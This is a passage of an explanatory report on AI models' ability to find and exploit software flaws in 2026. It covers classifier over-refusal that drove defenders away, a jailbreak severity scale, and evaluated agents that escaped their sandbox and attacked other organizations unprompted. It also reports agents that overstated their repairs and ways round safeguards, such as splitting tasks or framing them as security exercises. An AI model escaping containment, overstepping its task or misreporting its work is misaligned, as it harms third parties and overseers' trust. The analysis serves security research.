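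These figures probably overstate outright refusals, because the researchers also counted answers that avoided useful detail. The figures can't be applied to Fable 5, a much newer model with separate classifiers.

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. It expected the classifiers on Opus 5, released between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, SecurityWeek reported. With Fable 5.1, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). With Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% in early testing, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If both 60% reductions applied to the same user, that user would see about one-sixth as many cybersecurity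 blocks as with Fable 5.

Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. That suggests it could remove many false refusals without weakening its protection, although counts of blocks don't show how many of the blocked requests were harmless. Part of the earlier improvement came from allowing more kinds of requests. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 let everyone search source code for flaws, which Fable 5 had often blocked. They still block the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

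Anthropic has also lost some goodwill because of the blocks. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. A defender who switches to a model with weaker safeguards gets the work done, but Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring no longer cover it.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

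In June there was no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
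- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

The scores on the four axes add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If the score for capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

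Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something extremely valuable, so it would score high on the scale. A jailbreak that produces the same output today scores zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

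"Fix this code" would score very high for ease of discovery, since programmers type it every day and newspapers have printed it. The Amazon researchers used it on several flaws, so it has some breadth. The need for several manual steps would lower its score for ease of weaponization. But if Anthropic's retest is right, the capability gain was zero or close to it, and with no gain the other scores don't matter. If the same words also worked on flaws that no other model could find, the gain would be large and everyone would already have the technique. The severity of the June jailbreak therefore depends almost entirely on how hard the flaws were to find.

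Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares CJS with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale engineers use to rate the severity of software flaws. The basic CVSS score describes the flaw itself, so it does not fall when tools for finding the flaw improve. A CJS score needs a date because it describes the difference between one model and everything else on the market, which can change as other tools improve.

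That difference tends to shrink. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. Anthropic's own releases also shrink it. In the test of open-source programs, Opus 5 found flaws at almost the same rate as Mythos 5, and anyone can now use Opus 5 to search source code. By that measure, widely available models can find most of the flaws that Fable 5 can. Anthropic's category of high-risk flaw-finding has therefore become much smaller, even though Fable 5's abilities haven't changed.

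This is reasonable for deciding whether to spend effort on one particular jailbreak. Blocking Fable 5 from doing what an attacker can do with a free download achieves little. But a government may care more about the total amount of hacking that AI makes possible. Suppose five companies release models in turn, each slightly better than the last. The scale would give a jailbreak of any one of them a low score because it adds little to what was already available, yet attackers would end up far better equipped than at the start.

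The result also depends on who decides what counts as already available. Kimi K2.7 is an easy case, but a tool that is expensive to run or requires expert knowledge is less clear. A company that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an incentive to count such tools as available.

### Whether a model can fix code without finding flaws

Moussouris argues that no company can remove a model's ability to find flaws without harming defense. In this argument, the Amazon researchers' requests were defensive because they asked for fixes and for tests of those fixes. A model must be able to find a flaw to fix it, so removing the ability to find flaws also makes the model worse at fixing them. The software developer Willison (2026) agrees, and adds that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

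The second premise is mostly right. A model can fix a flaw without finding it if the user points it out, and Anthropic classes the repair of already identified flaws as benign. But the owner of the name program didn't know about the missing length check, and many of the most valuable fixes are for flaws that nobody has noticed, so the model has to find them first. It could fix a flaw without describing it, but this would hardly help, because the change to the code reveals the flaw.

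The first premise is more open to dispute. The researchers' words were defensive, but an attacker can type the same words and learn about the flaw from the patch. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) show that wording proves little. They wrote two requests for the same actions, which included collecting files that might hold passwords and then erasing the record of doing so. Three leading models refused the version with an openly malicious introduction and carried out the version without it.

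Linder and colleagues recommend ignoring what users say about their purpose and judging the technical content of the request. They grade requests partly by how much of an attack the model would carry out. A model that scans a private codebase for common vulnerabilities does a small part of an attack. It does much more if it also writes exploits for the flaws it finds, and nearly all of it if it then finds vulnerable targets and runs the exploits against them. The researchers weigh this against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests.

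Under this approach, "fix this code" is a low-concern request because it gives an attacker only the early part of the work, helps defenders, and is something legitimate users ask for all the time. Judging by content therefore supports Moussouris's conclusion about the June case, even though it gives no weight to the defensive wording. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit this approach by dividing a harmful task into small requests that each look innocent. In four of the Trajectory Labs sessions with Fable 5.1, testers who did this eventually obtained an exploit, with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps.

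If wording proves little and content can be split up, the remaining way to tell a defender from an attacker is to know who is asking and what they are allowed to do. A bank's security team may attack the bank's test systems but a stranger may not, even if both send the same request. A claim of authorization in the prompt doesn't prove permission, because anyone can make one. The models in the competition study were arguably right not to rely on such claims, though wrong to treat them as evidence of bad intent. Someone has to check identity outside the conversation, as Anthropic does when it vets organizations for access to Mythos. The main objection to relying on these checks is Moussouris's complaint that most organizations will never qualify.

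Her argument applies to finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes, but not necessarily to writing finished exploits, which defenders usually don't need for that work. The results for Opus 5 suggest that a model can be strong at finding flaws and much weaker at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate, because it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. A developer may therefore be able to limit some of a model's skill at attack without losing its ability to repair code, except for flaws where the test is itself an exploit.

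Anthropic left the ability in Fable 5 and only restricted access to it. How much the restrictions hinder defenders depends on the settings. Anthropic made them less of a hindrance by improving the classifiers' accuracy and by no longer trying to stop the public from using the model to find flaws in source code. The second change brought its policy close to what Moussouris had asked for in June. Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks the general public from using it for penetration testing or writing exploits.

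## What AI models can do in finding and exploiting flaws

How much a jailbreak helps an attacker depends on how capable the model is. By late 2026, many AI models could find real flaws in widely used software without human help, and the best could also turn some of those flaws into working attacks. There is much less public evidence about how attackers have used these abilities.

### How an agent looks for flaws

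Most of the results in this field come from agents. An agent is a model connected to tools so it can open files, run commands, look at what happens and decide what to do next. It can keep going for hours without anyone typing a new prompt.

To find a flaw in the program that copies a visitor's name into a space for 64 characters, an agent might start with the files that handle input from the internet, because outsiders can reach those. It finds that the line that copies the name doesn't check its length, which might let a long name overwrite nearby memory. To test this, it runs its own copy of the program and sends it a 200-character name. If the program crashes, the agent writes a report giving the line, the input that caused the crash and perhaps a suggested patch.

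The guess could also be wrong. Code in another file may already cut every name down to 64 characters, so no visitor can trigger the problem. An agent that runs the test will find that nothing happens and drop the guess, but a model that reads only the one file may still report a flaw. A maintainer (someone who looks after the software, often unpaid) then has to work out that the report is wrong.

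This kind of test works best for flaws that cause a crash. If a website shows one customer another customer's bill, the program runs without any error, and the agent has to know who is supposed to see what. Developers often use more agents to check the work of earlier ones. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a team that built six stages of agents, each challenging the work of the stage before. Another team ran ordinary scanning programs first, then had models sort the results and work out how an attacker might combine them.

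Press reports often blur the difference between finding a flaw, proving it and exploiting it. An agent has found a flaw when it points to code that really is vulnerable. It has proved the flaw when it produces an input that triggers it, such as a 200-character string. It has exploited the flaw when it uses it to gain something, such as control of the machine.

Models that are about equally good at the early steps can differ widely at the last one, as Mythos 5 and Opus 5 did in Anthropic's test on open-source programs. The gap was much wider between Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5 that Anthropic announced in April 2026, and the company's previous flagship model. Mythos Preview turned a set of flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while the previous model managed two, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier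 and David Lie in Schneier on Security.

### The November 2026 survey

Claims about these skills come from many places and are hard to compare. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) tried to put them all on one scale. The team, which includes researchers at NIST, collected about 53,000 sources, including academic papers, company reports and maintainers' accounts. AI agents searched and scored this material, and two of the researchers then checked each of the 128 entries in the final timeline.

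The scale, modeled on the levels of self-driving cars, is based on how much work a human still has to do. At level A3, an agent plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when the agent gets stuck. At A4, the agent finishes the task on a given target with no human help. At A5, it also picks its own targets. An agent reaches a level only if most of its results are correct. The researchers call the results "expert" if they are correct as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate.

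The table shows some of the main steps, all on real software and not on test problems.

| Date | What the survey counts as shown |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Models carry out single steps that a human specifies |
| Later in 2024 | Agents plan a whole search and find zero-days, with some human help |
| June 2025 | An agent from the company XBOW works unaided, and 72% of its 886 closed reports are genuine |
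| August 2025 | An agent for Android apps works unaided, and 97% of its reported zero-days are real |
| October 2025 | Agents write security patches unaided, and maintainers accept them |
| April 2026 | An agent using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 finds flaws in the Chrome browser unaided |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview gets expert results in code that specialists had examined for years |
| October 2026 | An agent using the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro gets expert results, with 94.5% of its reports true |

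Agents were therefore finding flaws on their own, with expert accuracy, about eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This supports what security experts told the government in June, that Mythos-class models were good at this work but "not uniquely good". Mythos Preview stood out for its success in heavily inspected code. As of November, the survey included no example of a publicly available system doing the same.

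The survey has important limits. It records the best result anyone has demonstrated, so an ordinary user with the same model may do much worse. It also measures accuracy by the share of reports that are true, because nobody knows how many flaws an agent missed. If a program had 100 flaws and an agent reported only the ten easiest to find, it would count as expert because all ten reports were correct.

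Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did most of the scoring, and some of the evidence concerned Anthropic's own products. The researchers' checks reduce the worry that this may have biased the scores. In the first round, the researchers agreed with the agents on only 10 of 16 ratings, so they tightened the rules and had the agents score everything again. They then agreed on 15 of 16.

Schneier and Lie write that models do best on the kinds of software they saw in training, such as browsers, the Linux kernel and popular open-source projects. They expect Mythos to be weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and custom banking software, but they warn that an attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the knowledge the model lacks.

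### How quickly other models catch up

In August 2026, four months after partners got Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM 5.3. Anthropic tested how well both models could exploit flaws in browser engines, the part of a browser that interprets web pages. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had little to gain from this result, which makes it more believable. CAISI, the US government's testing center, judged GLM 5.3 to be about four months behind the best American models.

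Other estimates of the gap are somewhat longer. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched the scores of closed models after about eight months. The UK AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI put the delay at four to seven months.

The Institute also tested Mythos and rated it substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the Institute's cyber ranges, according to *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, a post on a personal website. A cyber range is a simulated network that an attacker has to get through in many steps, so it tests persistence and planning as well as skill with code. A model that succeeds on one could still fail against a real network whose owners notice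 the attack and respond.

The number of new CVE records, the entries in the public catalog of flaws, is a rough check on whether models have made flaws much easier to find. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. Where they could date the code, severe flaws at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

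AI probably caused a good part of the increase in CVE records, but the records can't show how much, because fewer than 3% list an AI system as the finder and most list no tool at all. Two thirds of the increase came from six of the organizations that issue the records. Among records that credit someone, 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never received one before, as one would expect if models let less experienced people find flaws.

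### Project Glasswing and the question of false alarms

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. In April it set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. The program began with about 50 members and grew to roughly 150 in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

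Schneier and Lie complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that outside contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model flagged code that had no flaws. This omission is a concern because researchers had found that similar models could catch nearly every real flaw and also report convincing but nonexistent flaws in already patched code.

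Anthropic said in May that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects, and that the model estimated 6,202 of them to be high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms and, in a small number of cases, Anthropic itself had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. Anthropic said that 1,587 of those checked (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Another 493 were real but less serious than the model had estimated, and 165 were false alarms.

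False alarms were thus uncommon among the findings that the model rated most serious, though it overstated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws. The figures don't cover the 16,817 findings that it rated medium or low. They also don't show how often the model raises false alarms on sound code, which would require testing it on programs that experts believe are free of flaws.

The rate also seems to vary from project to project. The security firm VulnCheck describes a maintainer who received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. If nine in ten reports were valid everywhere, a result this bad would be very unlikely. By contrast, the survey cites wolfSSL, an encryption library, where 97% of reports were valid.

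By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had told maintainers about 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, up from 1,596 flaws in 281 projects in late May. According to the survey, an outside firm had reviewed 1,871 of the reports, and Anthropic had sent the other 3,216 directly to maintainers, so the 90.6% figure should not be applied to all 5,087.

Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. In May, when the share was even lower, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic should release the details. But a missing patch is weak evidence that a flaw isn't real, because maintainers also left most reports unfixed when they came in bulk from older, non-AI tools. Whether maintainers can keep up is part of the wider question of whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

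Some of the flaws were not new. VulnCheck found several cases where the patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. Similarly, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Independently finding a flaw that someone else already knows about is called rediscovery. These flaws are real, but they don't count as new discoveries.

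Glasswing's members keep their own counts, which are larger but harder to check because most of the flaws are in software that outsiders can't inspect. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, writes that members reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare alone found about 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

Schneier went further in May and said it was "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. AISLE had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models, which supports this view. But repeating a published discovery is easier than making it, because the searcher already knows there is something to find. The results on heavily inspected code suggest that Mythos Preview had an advantage in finding flaws in the spring, though a smaller one than its advantage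 in exploiting them.

### What government agencies found

The British government has published the most detail about its own use of these models. Its Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly in-person events where staff used leading AI models to scan public code from nine departments. Muncaster reports that the scans produced 407 findings. The most serious included ways to get past a login or run an attacker's code on a government machine. Some were zero-days, while others were already known and had other protections around them. The departments fixed every high-risk or critical flaw that they judged exploitable, and found no sign that anyone had used them.

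The AI models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. The organizers concluded that many models are similarly good at scanning code if people set up the task well, and that results still depended on human expertise. They also noted that agents flagged possible flaws faster than people could check them.

American agencies have said much less. The NSA tested Mythos on Microsoft software and compared it with the agency's other tools, according to *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The model's speed impressed the agency, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say which flaws it had found or whether the NSA already knew about them.

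It's also unclear whether the NSA has used Mythos to attack anyone. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of that newspaper's reporting, says about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it use the model for intelligence work. It adds that nobody had confirmed any use in offensive missions.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the NSA had access to Mythos in April but CISA, which defends civilian agencies, did not, although Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. The Next Web reported that CISA was also testing Mythos by late June, but did not report what CISA found.

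### The claim that Mythos broke into classified systems

Senator Mark Warner made the most dramatic claim about Mythos at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, the day before the order against Anthropic. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Rudd has not publicly confirmed saying it, and the NSA declined to comment.

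The remark spread after *The Economist* quoted it, and some people on social media took it to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then posted that it would be "a mistake to read that literally", according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out that caveat.

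On June 23 an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems through Project Glasswing, and that the model had found some vulnerabilities within hours. But the official said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

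A US official also told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. According to Defense One, the official said the work was red-teaming of internal networks, in which an organization authorizes a group to attack its systems to find weaknesses. Nobody has said that an outsider got into a classified system this way.

The official accounts support the "hours" in Warner's sentence, but only for finding flaws. They don't confirm that Mythos broke into anything, or that the test covered "almost all" classified systems. Warner may have heard about a list of flaws and described them as break-ins. Or Rudd may have described break-ins that officials later played down. The results are secret, and the narrower version comes from officials who would not give their names.

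Even on the narrower version, the test matters because government specialists are supposed to have examined these systems closely, and a model still found weaknesses within hours. But a red team usually starts with help that a foreign spy would lack, such as permission to connect to the network and some knowledge of how it works. Classified networks are generally cut off from the public internet, so an outside attacker would first need another way in.

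Warner argued that the government should be required to test powerful models before their release, but the June order reduced the government's own access. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, and Joshi's source said that the agency's red teams could no longer use Mythos at all. Another person told Defense One that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions.

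### AI in real attacks

In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could overtake current defenses within months. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* reports that they urged governments and businesses to prepare quickly. The agencies expected AI to speed up defense as well as attack. There was already some evidence of misuse in February, when Bengio and colleagues noted that, according to AI companies' own analyses, groups associated with states were using AI tools in their operations.

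Reports of attacks on governments increased toward the end of the year. The cases below come from Wright's *Governments of Canada and the U.K Become the Latest Targets* (2026).

| Target | What happened | What the public knows about AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese government agencies, July | A campaign of cyberattacks | The attackers seem to have had help from AI agents |
| The CIA and at least two other US spy agencies, reported November 24 | Attackers exposed some unclassified information | They apparently used an AI tool called Artex |
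| Canadian government, disclosed November 30 | Suspicious activity over several weeks, and a breach of an export permit website | The government blamed attackers "using AI-enabled tools" |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions, late November | A hack, after which the government took online benefits and pension services offline | The prime minister said AI appeared to have been used |

The reported damage in these cases was limited. Canada restored its export permit site within days. In Britain, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that no personal data appeared to have leaked. Millions of people there lost access to services because of the government's own precaution. In the American case, a person familiar with the matter said that the breach had not affected classified systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*).

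These brief descriptions leave open what AI did. "AI-enabled tools" could mean an agent that found a zero-day and wrote the exploit, or a chatbot that drafted a convincing email to get someone's password. Canada said it might take some websites offline while it applied security patches, which suggests that software flaws were involved there, but not that AI discovered them. Victims also have some reason to describe an attacker's tools as advanced, since that makes the breach look harder to prevent.

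Google's threat intelligence group said in November that it had seen both state-backed hackers and criminals use systems of several AI agents to speed up multi-step break-ins. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that one such system had turned flaws into working attacks on its own, and that the attackers had used it against real targets. This is evidence of AI exploiting flaws, which goes a step beyond the two cases that opened GAO's study. AI may not have found the flaws, though, because attackers can build exploits for flaws that are already public.

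There is better evidence of AI finding a new flaw and using it against a real company, though no criminal was behind the attack. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited unknown flaws in other organizations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack these targets. Hugging Face and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, both confirmed the events, and the survey counts the incident as the first A5 result. Wright adds that OpenAI agents had also broken into an Australian government site for Medicare statistics in June.

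If criminals could do the same routinely, attacks on newly announced flaws should be starting sooner. The survey found no sign of this so far. Among flaws that joined CISA's list of exploited flaws within 90 days of their CVE record, the typical delay has been two to five days in every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues also found no source that could attribute a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents. But their figures for the delay cover only flaws published up to mid-July 2026, before the attacks on Canada and Britain.

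## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A government that restricts a capable model assumes that wider access would help attackers more than defenders. Attackers' gains alone don't justify a restriction, because defenders use the same models and taking a model away from both can leave software less safe. Anthropic made a similar assumption when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company wanted to give defenders "a head start" before attackers had anything comparable.

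The evidence supports the assumption for a few months at a time, and more for some kinds of software than others. The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders can finish their part of the work.

### From discovery to installation

To fix a flaw, someone has to discover it, and the software's maker has to write and ship a patch. Each machine stays vulnerable until its owner installs the patch. Attackers can discover the flaw themselves, or wait for the patch and work backward from it to the flaw.

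Working backward from a patch to the flaw is often easier because the change to the code reveals the mistake. In the program that copies visitors' names, for example, the added line that rejects long names shows that the program did not handle them safely. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the patch "a roadmap to the bug". An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some owners have not yet patched, and the patch gap is the time during which attackers can use it.

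Suppose developers publish corrected source code on March 1 and release the finished update on March 15, and an owner installs it on March 31. An attacker who needs six weeks to turn the correction into an exploit is too late for this owner, but one who needs two days has four weeks to use it. A tool that speeds up only the attacker's work can therefore make a previously harmless delay dangerous.

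### Exploits built from published patches

Anthropic tested how much its models speed up turning security patches into exploits. Xiao and colleagues found that Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits when given 18 security patches for Firefox. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* reports that this took about twelve hours, and that the first exploit took less than one hour. Users did not get the patch for that flaw until Firefox 148 came out 18 days later. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits, and two older models produced one each.

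Keeping source code secret helps less than one might expect. Microsoft doesn't publish the code of Windows, so Mythos Preview had to compare compiled programs. It still built eight exploits that give an ordinary user administrator rights, working from patches for 21 flaws in the Windows kernel.

In June this worry was mostly about restricted models, but by October it applied to a model that anyone can download. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe an experiment by Epoch AI with Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes in its source code before it ships them, and describes them as ordinary improvements so that they don't stand out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers gave GLM 5.3 the current version of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever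 was public on the day of release, and told it to look for fixes that users didn't have yet. Working alone, it picked out the changes that concerned security and decided which flaws to combine.

Researchers asked GLM 5.3 to build a web page that steals a file from the computer of anyone who opens it, without a click or a download. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, but the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

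Some details make the result less alarming. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including a realistic offline environment and preliminary tests, so a beginner with $1,000 could not simply have repeated it. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on October 27, which should make the next attack harder. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models or better prompts.

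Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but the researchers doubt that this is fast enough. They suggest that developers keep security fixes private until the update is ready. This would remove the delay between a fix becoming public and the update's release, but not the delay while owners put off installing it.

### What happened when only defenders had the model

Project Glasswing came close to an experiment on the defenders' head start, because for several months its members had Mythos Preview and attackers had nothing as good. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses it to measure what the head start achieved. The data cover every CVE record published from January 2024 to October 2026, plus 720 entries that appear only in China's national database, 177,104 flaws in total.

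Mosk compares 13 Glasswing members, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, with 267 Chinese companies. Anthropic doesn't allow companies under Chinese control to use its models, so none of the 267 could ever join Glasswing. They did have weaker Chinese models, so the study measures what Mythos Preview adds beyond other AI tools, not what AI adds to unaided work.

The method measures how much more the members' disclosures grew than the Chinese companies' between October 2025 and September 2026. It assumes that both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no significant divergence between the groups before the members got the model. Repeating the analysis as if the program had started a year earlier also showed no effect, as it should.

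By this measure, access raised the number of flaws that members disclosed by about 120%. A typical member had disclosed 29 a month, and access added about 36. Members also disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, so the increase was not limited to minor ones. They took no longer than before to release fixes for flaws that outsiders reported through one large program, the Zero Day Initiative, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Suppliers of Linux also passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day.

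Outside researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws to software makers, quickly moved to software that Mythos Preview hadn't searched. Those who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Because they stayed in the business, some of the benefit spread beyond the members.

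The 120% figure depends heavily on the comparison group. Against 26 large companies outside China, the estimated increase is only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker. Part of the difference is due to timing, since the effect grew over the summer but this comparison has to stop in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing after that. But large Western companies are also more like the Glasswing members than Chinese router makers are.

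It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the model. Flaws that members credited to their own staff rose from about 4 to 32 a month per member. This is strong evidence that members were finding more, but these flaws account for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, and most outsiders didn't have Mythos Preview. Money may have mattered too, since Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a June essay by Epoch AI, the group thinks a surge in spending makes the real gain in discovery hard to judge.

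Before Glasswing, attackers exploited 1.4% of members' flaws within a month of publication. Afterward, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share can fall simply because companies publish more flaws. If a company publishes 100 flaws and later 200, and attackers use two each time, the share halves. Encouragingly, the extra disclosures apparently gave attackers little they could use, but the study can't show that Glasswing prevented attacks. With so few exploited flaws to count, it rules out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

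Mosk's data cover only flaws that companies disclosed, and don't show whether customers installed the patches. The study's estimate is roughly 470 extra disclosures a month, far below the 10,000 serious flaws that members reported finding in the first month. Repairs may have kept pace only with the disclosed flaws, while many others remained unrepaired.

### Attacking and repairing the same flaw

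Glasswing can't show what happens when attackers and defenders have the same model. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers asked AI agents to exploit a flaw and, in separate runs, to repair it. They used flaws with no public fix or description, so the agents could not look up the answers. Some were real, still unpatched flaws that the researchers had reported privately.

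The study covers five pieces of software, which the researchers do not name, and seven combinations of a model with the tools that run it. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a repair earns credit only if the program still works as intended.

| Software | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

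Agents scored higher on repair for two of the five pieces of software and higher on attack for the other three. Heldt and colleagues warn that the two scores measure different things, so a gap between them is not a precise measure of advantage. A more telling result is that no agent earned any credit for repairing two of the five, though some agents could attack them.

Whether AI did better at attack or repair also depended on the kind of flaw and the model. In two collections of cryptographic tasks, scores were higher for repair than for attack. Of 209 publicly known memory flaws, GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 and repaired 178. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better at repair than at attack, mainly because it was worse at attacking than GPT-5.5.

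Repairing a flaw is harder than exploiting it in one way, because an attacker needs only one input that works, while a defender has to stop all of them without breaking the program. Suppose the program that copies names also accepts them from an uploaded file. A patch that checks only the web form stops the original attack, but a long name in a file still gets through. Heldt and colleagues looked for this problem by trying other exploits after the original one had stopped working. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 tests, or about 18%. Some of these tests ran while the agent was still working, so the figure is not a failure rate for finished patches.

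In another experiment, an attacking agent could read each new patch before it responded, and it won 115 of 117 rounds. This result may overstate the attacker's advantage, because the attacker also won whenever the patch broke the program, and the researchers examined only five rounds in detail. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. In 9 of 12 cases in which an agent said it had completely repaired one of the nonpublic flaws, the repair did not get full marks. A maintainer who accepts such a patch on the agent's word may reveal where a flaw is without fixing it.

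### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Mozilla and Bruce Schneier argue that defenders should win in the end. A program contains a finite number of flaws, and its owner can scan it before anyone else gets a copy. Attackers have always had an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. That advantage disappears if models become good enough to find nearly every flaw.

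Firefox is the strongest example for the view that defenders gain more. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in it, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*, and Mozilla can send a fix to most users automatically. Mosk's study also supports this view. Attackers were not using most of the extra flaws that Glasswing members disclosed, so companies seem to have found them first.

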